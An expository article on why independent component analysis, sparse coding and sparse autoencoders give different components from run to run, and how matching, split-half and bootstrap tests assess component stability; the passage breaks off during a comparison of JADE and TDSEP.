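# Run-to-run instability of independent component analysis and how to test the stability of components

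## What ICA, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders estimate

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for estimating the separate sources behind mixed recordings. Neuroscientists use it on brain recordings, where every sensor picks up a blend of many processes. Sparse coding, which came from vision research, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on the internal activity of language and vision models, solve a closely related problem. All three methods take a large set of measurements and return a list of directions in the measurement space, with a number for how strongly each direction is present in each measurement.

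Most algorithms for these methods start from random values and improve them step by step, so a second fit to the same data may produce a different list of components. One complete fit is called a run, and the number that fixes its random choices is called its seed. Whether two runs really disagree depends on what the methods estimate and what they leave undetermined by design.

### Two speakers, two microphones

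Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with a room in which two people talk at once and two microphones record them. Call the speech signals s₁ and s₂ and the recordings x₁ and x₂. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The weights depend on how far each microphone is from each speaker. In matrix notation, the recordings are x = As, where s contains the sources and A is the mixing matrix. The same equation holds for any number n of recordings and sources. ICA aims to estimate the unmixing matrix W, the inverse of A, from x alone, and so recover the sources as s = Wx. A component is one estimated source signal together with its direction in data space, which is the column of A that contains the source's weight at every microphone.

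Because A and s are both unknown, infinitely many solutions fit the equations. ICA narrows them down by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. It also assumes that at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

A plot shows why this is enough. If two independent sources have values spread evenly over the same range, plotting one against the other fills a square. Mixing them with weights 2 and 3 in the first recording and 2 and 1 in the second turns the square into a parallelogram in the plot of x₁ against x₂. Its edges run along (2, 2) and (3, 1), the columns of A. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so even unlimited data would leave the source directions undetermined.

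Looking for edges works only with evenly spread sources, and practical algorithms use a different method. They usually begin with whitening, a linear transformation that gives every variable a variance of one and removes the correlations between variables. With two recordings, whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one, and the algorithm still has to find the angle of the tilt. With n recordings, n(n − 1)/2 of the original n² unknowns remain, which is 190 of 400 when n is 20.

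The algorithms find the rotation by searching for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. This works because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, a consequence of the central limit theorem. A direction that mixes the two speakers therefore gives a more Gaussian signal than a direction that isolates one of them. One measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, which is based on the fourth power of the signal and is zero for a Gaussian, though a few outliers can distort it. Another is negentropy, the difference between the entropy of the signal and that of a Gaussian with the same variance.

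When the model holds exactly, this search has 2n peaks, one at s and one at −s for each source s, so every peak recovers a source up to sign. Otherwise, the search still finds directions in which the data are far from Gaussian, but these may not correspond to sources.

### More atoms than dimensions

Basic ICA assumes that there are as many sources as recordings. Sparse coding drops this limit and assumes sparsity instead of independence. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field proposed that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one natural image. Each pattern is called an atom, and the whole set is called a dictionary.

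Their algorithm minimises the sum of two terms: the squared error between an image patch and its reconstruction as a weighted sum of atoms, and a penalty that is higher when the weights are spread over many atoms than when they are concentrated in a few. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm finds the weights that minimise this sum for each patch, adjusts the atoms slightly to lower the average across patches, and repeats. On patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of the American northwest, 192 atoms stabilised after about 4,000 such updates. Most had become small, oriented, edge-like patterns, similar to those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

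The atoms in this procedure need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the data has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. One data point then has many possible descriptions. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, treat overcomplete coding as a generalisation of ICA and give the case of three sources in two channels. Any point in a plane can be written as a combination of three given directions in infinitely many ways, and A no longer has an inverse that would pick one. The sparseness assumption selects the combination with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which needs at most two of the three directions. In their small two-dimensional tests, the learned directions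 matched the true ones every time, from random starts. These tests used clean artificial data with three or four sources, far fewer than the number of atoms in the dictionaries that people now train on neural networks.

### Dictionaries for neural networks

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called its activations. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Single entries tend to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with few concepts active on any token. If this is right, finding the concepts is a sparse coding problem.

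A sparse autoencoder attacks it with a small neural network in two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. The columns of D are the atoms. Each unit of the autoencoder is a feature, which has an encoder direction (its row of E), a decoder direction (its atom) and activations (its entry of z on every token). Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each data point, whereas the autoencoder computes a code with one matrix multiplication. This makes it fast enough to train on billions of tokens, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that such a simple encoder cannot always find the code that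 a search would.

Two kinds of sparse autoencoder are common in the literature. ReLU-with-L1 autoencoders set negative entries of the code to zero and minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the code's entries. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest entries, set the rest to zero and minimise the reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred TopK because the L1 penalty also shrinks entries that should stay large, and because k directly sets the number of active features. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on activations of GPT-4. The procedure is the same for vision models, with image patches in place of words.

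ICA is still competitive with sparse autoencoders on language-model activations. Cunningham and colleagues ran it as a baseline and had a language model grade how well short descriptions predicted each feature's activity. The sparse autoencoder scored higher overall, but by layer 4 the two methods scored about the same.

### Why order, sign and scale are arbitrary

In the model x = As, doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves the recordings unchanged, so no data can determine a source's scale. By convention, ICA gives every source a variance of one. The sign is still free, because multiplying both the source and its column by −1 also changes nothing. The order is free too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues write in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections* that only the directions can be recovered. Two runs can therefore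 recover the same two speakers perfectly and still look unrelated, because the first speaker may be component 1 in one run and component 2, with its sign flipped, in the other.

The order of features in a sparse autoencoder is just as arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that permuting the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns to match leaves the function and the features unchanged, though the weights may look very different. Scale would also be arbitrary in a ReLU autoencoder, so the usual training recipe holds every atom at length one. Without that constraint, an L1 autoencoder could avoid its penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms.

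Unlike ICA sources, ReLU and TopK codes have no negative entries, so one atom cannot also represent the opposite direction. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained dictionaries often contained a direction and its near-opposite as two separate atoms.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tests a matching procedure by permuting and rescaling an autoencoder's features so that each feature's contribution stays the same. The procedure must recover the permutation to pass.

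### Matching the components of two runs

Any comparison of runs needs a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing. For ICA, Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, use the absolute value of the correlation between two estimated source signals across all samples. This value is 1 both for identical signals and for a signal and its negative, so the arbitrary sign doesn't affect it. For dictionaries, the usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. On whitened data, the correlation between the signals obtained by projecting onto two directions equals the cosine similarity of those directions.

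Suppose run A and run B each return three directions in a three-dimensional space. The cosines between them are as follows.

| | B1 = (0, 0.8, 0.6) | B2 = (−1, 0, 0) | B3 = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A2 = (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.8 |

If we ignore signs for now, nearest-neighbour matching matches each direction in run A to the most similar one in run B. A1 goes to B2 with similarity 1, A2 goes to B1 with 0.8, and A3 also goes to B1, with 0.96. The average similarity is 0.92, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though two directions were matched to B1 and none to B3.

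One-to-one matching gives each component exactly one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. There are 6 possible pairings for three components and more than two quintillion for twenty. Here the best pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, with an average similarity of 0.87. A3 is not paired with B1, its closest counterpart, because that would leave A2 with a partner at right angles to it.

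With signed cosines, A1 and B2 no longer match because they are opposites, and the best one-to-one pairing changes completely. A3 is now paired with B1, the other two pairs have similarity 0, and the average falls to 0.32. Absolute cosines are clearly right for ICA. They are debatable for a sparse autoencoder with non-negative codes, because they would count A1 and B2 as the same feature although the two respond to opposite inputs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) nonetheless uses absolute cosines.

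The sharing problem mainly affects overcomplete dictionaries. Many ICA algorithms force the components of a run to be uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with any component of another run add up to at most 1, and two of them cannot both correlate above 0.71 with it. Even for sparse autoencoders, the choice of matching rule often makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose compared the two rules on a pair of autoencoders with about 32,000 features each and got the same similarity for the vast majority of features, though they prefer one-to-one matching on principle. A harder limitation is that the decoder cosine compares only the directions that features add. Li points out that two features can add the same direction and be active on different parts of an image.

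### Which components to take seriously

An ICA run returns as many components as the analyst asked for, and a sparse autoencoder has as many features as its designer gave it. Himberg and Hyvärinen note that nobody knows which ICA components should be taken seriously. Methods of this type always give an answer from within their model class, as Meinecke and colleagues observe, so twenty channels of pure noise would normally still yield twenty components. Meinecke and colleagues had encountered the problem in magnetic recordings of the brain, where many components looked meaningless and picking out the promising ones required some medical knowledge.

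Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method of reducing many measurements to a few, gives the same answer every time it is run on the same data, whereas ICA may not. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance, and they do not depend on where the computation starts. They are unique only if no two eigenvalues (the variances along them) are equal, as *Seven confluence principles* sets out. If two are equal, any rotation of that pair of eigenvectors is equally valid. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, as it is in ICA, and *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* fixes it by flipping each component until its mean is positive. ICA starts its search from whitened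 data, in which every direction has a variance of one, so PCA has no basis for choosing one rotation over another.

PCA is repeatable, but it is not a good guide to sources. It returns perpendicular directions even when the true ones are not perpendicular. Olshausen and Field also found that the principal components of natural image patches looked identical to those of images with scrambled phases, which keep the overall mix of coarse and fine detail but lose the lines and edges. ICA and sparse coding can pick up this lost structure, but Matsuda and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Unique estimation in EEG analysis by the ordering ICA*, count fluctuating results among the serious disadvantages of traditional ICA algorithms. To address this instability, Himberg and Hyvärinen developed ICASSO, a program that runs ICA many times and shows which components recur.

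## How much ICA results vary between runs, and why

How much two ICA runs differ depends strongly on the algorithm and its settings. On the same brain recordings, one popular algorithm gave nearly the same result every time, but another, with its default settings, did not.

### Thirty runs on the same brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Every blink adds a large swing to these voltages, strongest at the front of the head. Researchers often remove it by running ICA, deleting the component that follows the blinks and adding the remaining components back together. If the blink component changes from run to run, the cleaned recording changes too.

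In *Variability of ICA decomposition may impact EEG signals*, Pontifex, Gwizdala and colleagues measured this effect in 32 students, who each watched a screen for about nine minutes and pressed a button when a rare target appeared. They ran three algorithms 30 times each on every student's complete recording. Each run used the same data, so any difference had to come from the algorithm. SOBI, which separates sources by their correlations over time, has no random step and served as a check on the method. Infomax always started from the same weights but went through the data points in random order. FastICA started from random weights.

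After each run, an automatic procedure found and removed the blink components. The team then measured how much the blinks had shrunk and the height of the P3, a voltage peak 300 to 700 milliseconds after a rare target. The table gives the interquartile range over the 30 runs (the width of the middle half of the results), averaged over students and scalp regions.

| Algorithm | Spread of P3 height (microvolts) | Spread of blink reduction (percentage points) |
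|---|---|---|
| SOBI | 0 | 0 |
| Infomax | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| FastICA, default settings | 0.66 | 19.1 |
| FastICA, three times the iteration limit | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| FastICA, components estimated in parallel | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| FastICA, in parallel, with the tanh function | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| The same, always from one fixed start | 0 | 0 |

With default FastICA, the spread in P3 height was about 7% of the typical height of about 8.9 microvolts. At the back of the head, the spread in blink reduction reached 33 percentage points. Pontifex and colleagues consider this variation large enough to influence experimental findings. The risk is greater for conclusions about one person than for group averages. If the errors are independent between people, they would shift the mean of 32 students by less than a tenth of a microvolt.

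The lower rows of the table show that raising the iteration limit hardly reduced the variation, so the runs were not simply stopping too early. Estimating all components in parallel cut the variation by about 80%. By default, this version of FastICA finds one component at a time and removes it from the data before looking for the next, so an error in an early component affects all later ones. The order in which it finds the components also depends on the random start.

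Fixing the starting point removed the variation entirely, but only because every run then repeated the same calculation. Pontifex and colleagues point out that the fixed result is still one of many the algorithm could have returned, and others may be better. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality, since SOBI's results never varied but it removed 69% of the blink signal, compared with 82% for infomax.

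### Eight runs on language-model embeddings

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, found much closer agreement on a different kind of data. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For four models and ten languages, they took 5,000 English sentences with their translations and fitted FastICA with 32 components eight times, each from a different random start. They focused mainly on the component on which a sentence and its translation differ most, which they call the peak.

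For two of the four models, the eight runs agreed on the peak in all ten languages. For the other two, they agreed in nine and seven languages, for a total of 36 of 40 cases. In one of the exceptions, the model bge-m3 with Ukrainian, six runs found one direction and the other two agreed on a different one.

This result is less general than it looks, because Myntti and colleagues chose models and data with a pronounced peak and judged agreement mainly on that single component. The other 31 components may well vary more. They also used the scikit-learn version of FastICA, which estimates components in parallel by default, and this probably made the runs agree more. The amount of data does not explain the difference from the EEG results, since the EEG recordings had about 148 data points for every weight that ICA had to estimate and the embeddings had only about 10. However, EEG samples taken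 a millisecond apart are nearly identical, so the EEG figure overstates the amount of independent data.

### Searches that end in the wrong place

FastICA looks for a direction w of length one along which the data are far from Gaussian. If it measures this by kurtosis, each step computes

w ← 3w − E[(wᵀx)³x]

and rescales the result to length one. Here x is the whitened data and E is the average over data points. Let wᵢ be the cosine similarity between w and the direction of source i, and κᵢ the kurtosis of that source. With unlimited data, the step changes each wᵢ into −κᵢwᵢ³ before rescaling.

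Suppose two sources have equal kurtosis. Each step then cubes the ratio of the two cosines. If w starts at (0.8, 0.6), the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004, so after three steps w points almost exactly at the first source. If w had started closer to the second source, it would have ended there instead, which is harmless because the order of components is arbitrary.

If a run starts exactly halfway between the two sources, the ratio is 1, and the cube of 1 is 1, so w stays where it is. Wei (2014), in *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions*, calls this a spurious solution, meaning a FastICA output that is not the direction of any source. With kurtosis, the halfway point is unstable, since any small deviation from it triples at each step. But FastICA usually stops when two successive directions are nearly the same, and steps near the halfway point are small,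 so a run that starts close to it can stop before it has moved away. Wei shows that the rate of this false convergence is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so a tolerance 100 times smaller makes it about ten times rarer. Requiring each run to take at least ten steps also works.

Other spurious solutions remain even with a stricter stopping rule. Because outliers distort kurtosis, many users replace the cube in the formula with a function that grows more slowly, such as tanh. Wei found that FastICA with tanh can converge to a mixture of two sources if the values of both cluster around two unequal peaks. In simulations with five sources, one such source did no harm, but two produced spurious solutions even with 10,000 data points. In another example, with the fifth power in place of the cube, the mixture halfway between two sources was the global maximum of the function that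 FastICA optimises. Almost any starting point between the two sources led to that mixture, so repeated runs would mostly agree on the wrong answer.

Wei therefore recommends kurtosis for a first run when data are plentiful. However, Pontifex and colleagues got slightly steadier results on EEG with tanh than with the cube. Both can be right, because the better choice depends on the distributions of the sources, which the analyst does not know beforehand.

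The discussion so far assumed unlimited data. In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) state that with a finite sample, the number of local optima may grow exponentially with the number of sources. Most of these optima need not be near any source.

Random starts help little in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions with 1,000 sources, a random start's cosine similarity to the nearest source is typically about 0.11, and the best of a thousand starts reaches only about 0.16. The pull towards a source depends on the cube of the cosine, which is about 0.001 for a cosine of 0.11, so random fluctuations in the sample can easily outweigh it. Auddy and Yuan show that the number of random starts needed to get close to a source grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. They propose calculating a good starting point from the data instead, and prove that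 this works once the number of data points is large enough compared with n².

If local optima are the cause, runs on the same data from different starting points should fall into a few tight groups, each with a different value of the optimised function. The six-against-two split for Ukrainian looks like such a case. The effect also appears with few channels. In *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues artificially mixed five signals and found that FastICA sometimes got stuck, so runs that differed only in their starting point gave different results.

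### Optima that move with the sample

Even a perfect search would return the optimum for one sample, and another sample from the same sources would have a different optimum. Auddy and Yuan prove that no method can guarantee an average error much below √(n/N), where N is the number of independent data points and the error is the sine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one. Halving the error thus takes four times as much data.

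For methods that maximise sample kurtosis, the direction with the highest kurtosis is close to perpendicular to every true source if N is much smaller than n².

A single data point can cause this. With n = 100, a typical whitened data point lies about √100 = 10 from the origin. Its value along the direction from the origin to the point is about 10, and the fourth power of 10 is 10,000. In a sample of 2,000 points, it adds 10,000/2,000 = 5 to the average that defines kurtosis. The other points together contribute roughly what a Gaussian would, which corresponds to a kurtosis of zero. So the direction of one arbitrary data point has a kurtosis of about 5, while a source with a Laplace distribution, a standard example of a sharply peaked signal, has a kurtosis of 3. With 200,000 points, the same data point would add only 0.05.

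Auddy and Yuan construct an estimator that needs a sample proportional only to n, the number of components, but it is impractical to compute unless n is small. They also prove that a broad class of fast algorithms needs about n² data points, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the algorithm optimises. That is roughly 1,000 data points for 32 components and a million for 1,000, times an unspecified constant.

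Wei notes that a small sample can also cause FastICA to settle at a halfway point that would repel it if the data were unlimited. In 10,000 simulated trials with five sources, kurtosis gave almost no bad estimates with 5,000 or more data points, but with fewer than 500 it was no better than tanh.

Rerunning an algorithm on the same data cannot reveal this kind of error, because the optimum stays in the same place. The zero for SOBI in the EEG experiment therefore does not mean that a second recording of the same student would have given the same components. Detecting the error requires changing the data, for instance by fitting each half of a recording separately. If the differences between fits come from the limited sample, they should shrink as the recording gets longer.

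### Gaussian sources

Some sources cannot be separated, however much data is available. If at most one source is Gaussian, the columns of the mixing matrix A are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. Auddy and Yuan credit this result to a 1994 paper by Pierre Comon.

To see what goes wrong with two, let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and variance one, and rotate them by an angle φ:

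s₁′ = cos φ · s₁ + sin φ · s₂

s₂′ = −sin φ · s₁ + cos φ · s₂

Each new signal has variance cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. Their covariance is −cos φ sin φ + sin φ cos φ = 0, so they are uncorrelated. They are also jointly Gaussian, because they are linear combinations of independent Gaussians, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent. The rotated signals therefore satisfy every assumption about the sources as well as the original ones do, whatever the angle.

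In this case both kurtoses are zero, so the FastICA step that changes wᵢ into −κᵢwᵢ³ gives zero in every direction and provides no basis for choosing one. On real data, chance fluctuations make one angle look slightly better than the others, and the algorithm returns that angle.

A single Gaussian source does not stop ICA from recovering every source, because once the others are known, only one direction is left for it. With two Gaussian sources, ICA can still recover the others, but it cannot separate the Gaussian two. For example, if a recording mixes two voices with two Gaussian noises, ICA can recover the voices and the plane that contains the noises, but not the axes within that plane. The plane can stay the same across runs while its axes rotate freely, which matters when choosing what to vary between runs.

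In practice, sources that are close to Gaussian cause the same trouble. The sample kurtosis of a Gaussian signal has a standard deviation of about √(24/N), or 0.07 for 5,000 data points, so a source whose true kurtosis is of that size is hard to tell from a Gaussian. One of the speech signals that Stögbauer and colleagues used had a nearly Gaussian distribution, and FastICA had difficulty separating it from Gaussian noise.

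Stögbauer and colleagues also devised a direct test for this problem, based on mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only if two variables are independent. They take two components returned by ICA, remix them at many angles between 0° and 90°, and estimate the mutual information at each angle. If the mutual information has a clear minimum, the two components are well determined. If it hardly changes with the angle, other mixtures of the two would have been just as good. For two Gaussians, it is near zero at every angle.

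### Sources that depend on each other

The same test gives a different result when the sources are not independent in the first place. Stögbauer and colleagues mixed seven signals: two voices, two Gaussian noises, one evenly distributed noise, and a sine and a cosine wave of the same frequency. A sine and a cosine are uncorrelated but far from independent, since the value of one fixes the other up to its sign. Rotating them gives

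cos φ · sin t + sin φ · cos t = sin(t + φ),

which is the same wave, shifted in time. The second signal shifts in the same way, so the result is again a sine and a cosine, and no angle is better than another.

Kurtosis leads to the same conclusion. The table compares three pairs of signals before and after a rotation by 45°.

| Pair of sources | Kurtosis at 0° | Kurtosis at 45° | Mutual information |
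|---|---|---|---|
| Two evenly distributed noises | −1.2 | −0.6 | Zero at 0°, higher at 45° |
| Two Gaussian noises | 0 | 0 | Zero at every angle |
| Sine and cosine | −1.5 | −1.5 | High at every angle |

The sine and the cosine are not independent, so ICA cannot separate them, even though both are clearly non-Gaussian and so meet Comon's condition on Gaussian sources. In the experiment, mutual information was high and flat between the two waves, and low and flat between the two Gaussian noises. The two voices and the evenly distributed noise each had a clear minimum with every other signal, and the algorithm separated them correctly.

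Dependence of this kind is common in real recordings. Stögbauer and colleagues analysed five seconds of data from eight electrodes on the abdomen and chest of a pregnant woman. The mother's heartbeat dominated two components, and the child's dominated a third. The mother's two components had clearly non-zero mutual information. Both came from the same heart, so there was no reason to expect a unique way of dividing its signal between them.

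Chemical spectra have a similar problem, because related compounds absorb light at many of the same frequencies. In 7,000 artificial mixtures of three infrared spectra, FastICA did better when given the second derivative of each spectrum, which differs more between compounds than the spectrum itself. Preparing the data this way made the model fit better, which more runs could not have done.

Measurement noise is another departure from the model x = As. When Stögbauer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to two mixed signals, the curve of mutual information became flatter and its minimum shifted. The flatter curve makes results vary more between runs. The shifted minimum also makes them wrong on average, and comparing runs does not reveal this error.

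Whitening can also do harm when sources are dependent, because it restricts the search to uncorrelated components, and the least dependent components may be slightly correlated.

### Asking for too many components

Setting the number of components too high combines several of the causes above. ICA programs commonly use PCA to reduce the data to the chosen number of dimensions, then whiten them. Each additional dimension has less variance than the last, but whitening scales them all to a variance of one. If the added dimensions contain mostly noise, and that noise is close to Gaussian, ICA cannot separate them. The n² threshold for the sample size also rises.

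There is little direct evidence. In preliminary experiments, Myntti and colleagues found that FastICA with many components either failed to converge or showed no peak. They then compared several settings, including 32, 64 and 128 components, and found the clearest peaks with 32 and 64. They attribute this to their small and homogeneous data sets.

The n² threshold suggests a similar explanation. The 5,000 pairs give 10,000 embeddings, more than 64² (4,096) but fewer than 128² (16,384). The match may be a coincidence, because the theory does not give the constant factor and some of their data sets were much smaller. In the EEG experiment, Pontifex and colleagues extracted as many components as channels, about 60, without reducing the dimensionality first. They did not test whether extracting fewer would have made FastICA more stable.

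An analyst who suspects this cause can repeat the fit with fewer components. Components that reflect a strong source should still appear, but those made of noise may not. A run that reaches its iteration limit without converging is another warning sign.

### When sparse data determine the dictionary

Sparse coding does not assume independent sources, so Comon's condition does not apply to it. Its uniqueness theory starts from the number of atoms each data point uses. Suppose every data point is y = Aa, where A contains m atoms in n dimensions and the code a has at most k non-zero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when such data have only one sparse description, apart from the order and scale of the atoms.

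The case k = 1 is easy because each data point is a multiple of one atom and so lies on that atom's line through the origin. Any other dictionary of m atoms that describes each point with a single atom must use the same m lines, and one data point per atom is enough to determine them.

When k = 2, each data point lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. An atom that occurs with several others lies in several of these planes, on the line where they meet. The planes therefore determine the atoms, provided there are enough data points to determine the planes. The proof for larger k uses the same idea with k-dimensional subspaces.

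For this to work, different sparse codes must give different data points. This is the spark condition: if Aa₁ = Aa₂ and both codes have at most k non-zero entries, then a₁ = a₂. Equivalently, any 2k atoms must be linearly independent. Almost every matrix satisfies the condition if n is at least 2k. Three atoms in a plane, no two on the same line, satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because any point in the plane is a combination of any two of the atoms.

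Hillar and Sommer prove that, under the spark condition and with enough data, every dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes is the original one, regardless of which algorithm found it.

In one version of the theorem, enough data means k + 1 random data points for every possible set of k atoms. For the 192 atoms that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs, that would be about 12 billion data points if each image patch used five atoms, and about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ if it used ten. For a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, 32 of them active at a time, the number has more than a hundred digits.

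Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend the theory to noisy data. They prove that the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the noise if the noise is below a certain limit. They also show that the data don't have to include every set of k atoms. As few as m sets can suffice if, for each atom, the sets containing it have no other atom in common.

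If two atoms always occur together, the data determine only the plane they span, and any other two directions in that plane describe the data equally well. The two atoms then cannot be separated, just as ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources.

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem still requires many data points for each set of active atoms, about two trillion in total for 64 atoms with eight active at a time. In their demonstration of this case, FastICA recovered the atoms from what was almost certainly far less data, though less precisely as the noise increased. The sample sizes in these theorems guarantee uniqueness, but smaller samples may also determine the dictionary.

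Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that supports this. Researchers used a random matrix to compress patches of photographs to half as many dimensions, then applied sparse coding. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like patterns. This suggests that the codes were the same as they would have been without compression.

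A dictionary with too many atoms can still contain most of the true ones. Suppose each of the m true atoms occurs in r of the sets, and the dictionary has p extra atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that at least m − (r − 1)p of the true atoms are recovered, up to noise, if p is less than m/(r − 1). With 100 true atoms and r = 3, at least 80 are recovered if the dictionary has ten extra atoms, but the guarantee no longer applies if it has 50. Any such guarantee must limit the dictionary's size, because a dictionary with one atom for every data point would describe any data perfectly.

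These conditions can rarely be checked on real data. Nobody knows the true k or m for natural images or for the activations of a language model. Testing the spark condition is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large dictionaries. Restricted isometry, a related but stronger condition, is used in methods for making dictionaries agree. Near-duplicate atoms also weaken the guarantee, because the permitted noise shrinks to zero as two atoms approach the same direction.

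The theorems also do not guarantee that an algorithm will find a dictionary that reproduces the data closely enough. Sparse autoencoders always leave some reconstruction error, which may exceed the noise the theorems allow. If two autoencoders learn different dictionaries from the same activations, at least one of the theorems' conditions must have failed, but the theorems cannot be used to tell which one.

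## Choosing what to vary: starting points, data resamples or added noise

A stability test runs ICA many times, and what it changes between runs determines which causes of instability it can detect. Changing the starting point shows whether the search ends in different optima, while changing the data sample shows whether the optimum itself moves. In *Independent component analysis and beyond*, Harmeling (2004) follows Himberg and colleagues in calling agreement across starting points algorithmic reliability and agreement across samples statistical reliability. A component can be algorithmically reliable and still disappear when the sample changes.

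### New starting points on the same data

If runs on the same data disagree, the search is stopping too early or getting stuck, and a different algorithm or stricter settings may help. Agreement shows only that the search keeps finding the same optimum for that one sample.

An algorithm with no random step, such as SOBI, passes this test automatically, and so does FastICA if it always starts from the same point.

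Runs with random starts can also return the same component when it is only a chance feature of the sample. In the earlier example of a small sample in 100 dimensions, a single data point gave its own direction a high kurtosis. Every run that reaches this peak returns the same meaningless component. Two Gaussian sources cause a similar problem, because a thorough search always finds the angle that happens to score best in that sample.

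For this reason, Groppe, Makeig and Kutas (2008) warn in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons* that restarts alone probably overestimate reliability. Harmeling is more lenient, arguing that both kinds of reliability measure the strength of the statistical structure that the algorithm uses. That is true of the structure in the sample, but in a small sample even strong structure can arise by chance.

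A method may make other random choices besides its starting weights. Infomax went through the EEG data in random order, and sparse autoencoders have random starting weights and a random order of training batches. A test that fixes one of these can't measure its effect.

### The bootstrap, step by step

The most direct way to test the effect of the sample is to record new data, but this is often expensive or impossible. The bootstrap imitates new data by drawing N points at random, with replacement, from the N available. Some points occur several times, and each point has a probability of (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%, of not occurring. The data point that causes the high kurtosis is therefore missing from more than a third of the resamples. In others, a different point may occur several times and produce an even higher peak, so the meaningless component changes from run to run.

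Meinecke and colleagues built a test for ICA on this idea:

1. Run ICA on the full data and compute the separated signals y = Wx.
2. Draw many bootstrap resamples from y and whiten each of them.
3. Run ICA on every resample. Because the data are white, the result is a rotation matrix.
4. Describe each rotation by a set of angles αᵢⱼ, one for each pair of components i and j.
5. Compute the variance of each angle over the resamples. The uncertainty Uᵢ of component i is the largest variance among the pairs that include i.

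The initial separation makes the runs comparable. If a resample gives the same components as the full data, there is nothing left to separate, so the rotation is the identity matrix and all angles are zero. Without this step, the angles would be large and hard to compare, because in more than two dimensions the result of several rotations depends on their order.

Suppose there are three components, and the variances are 0.1 for α₁₂ and 0.001 for α₁₃ and α₂₃. Then U₁ and U₂ are 0.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 18°, and U₃ is 0.001, or about 2°. Component 3 is stable. Components 1 and 2 rotate into each other but hardly mix with component 3.

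To check the uncertainty score against the actual separation error, Meinecke and colleagues mixed pairs of known signals (speech, music and random numbers) with varying amounts of Gaussian noise. They measured the error as the angle between the estimated and true directions. On average, the error rose with the uncertainty. When the uncertainty was 0.015, a standard deviation of 7°, most errors were close to zero. When it was 0.177, or 24°, the errors were spread over a wide range. An angle that took every value between −45° and 45° equally often would have a variance of 0.21, so an estimate with an uncertainty of 0.177 gives almost no information about the true direction.

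These tests used only two sources at a time. Meinecke and colleagues compared the algorithms JADE and TDSEP on a mixture of five signals: two audio signals, one uniformly distributed noise and two Gaussian noises. JADE uses fourth-order statistics, which are related to kurtosis, while TDSEP uses correlations over time, as SOBI does.

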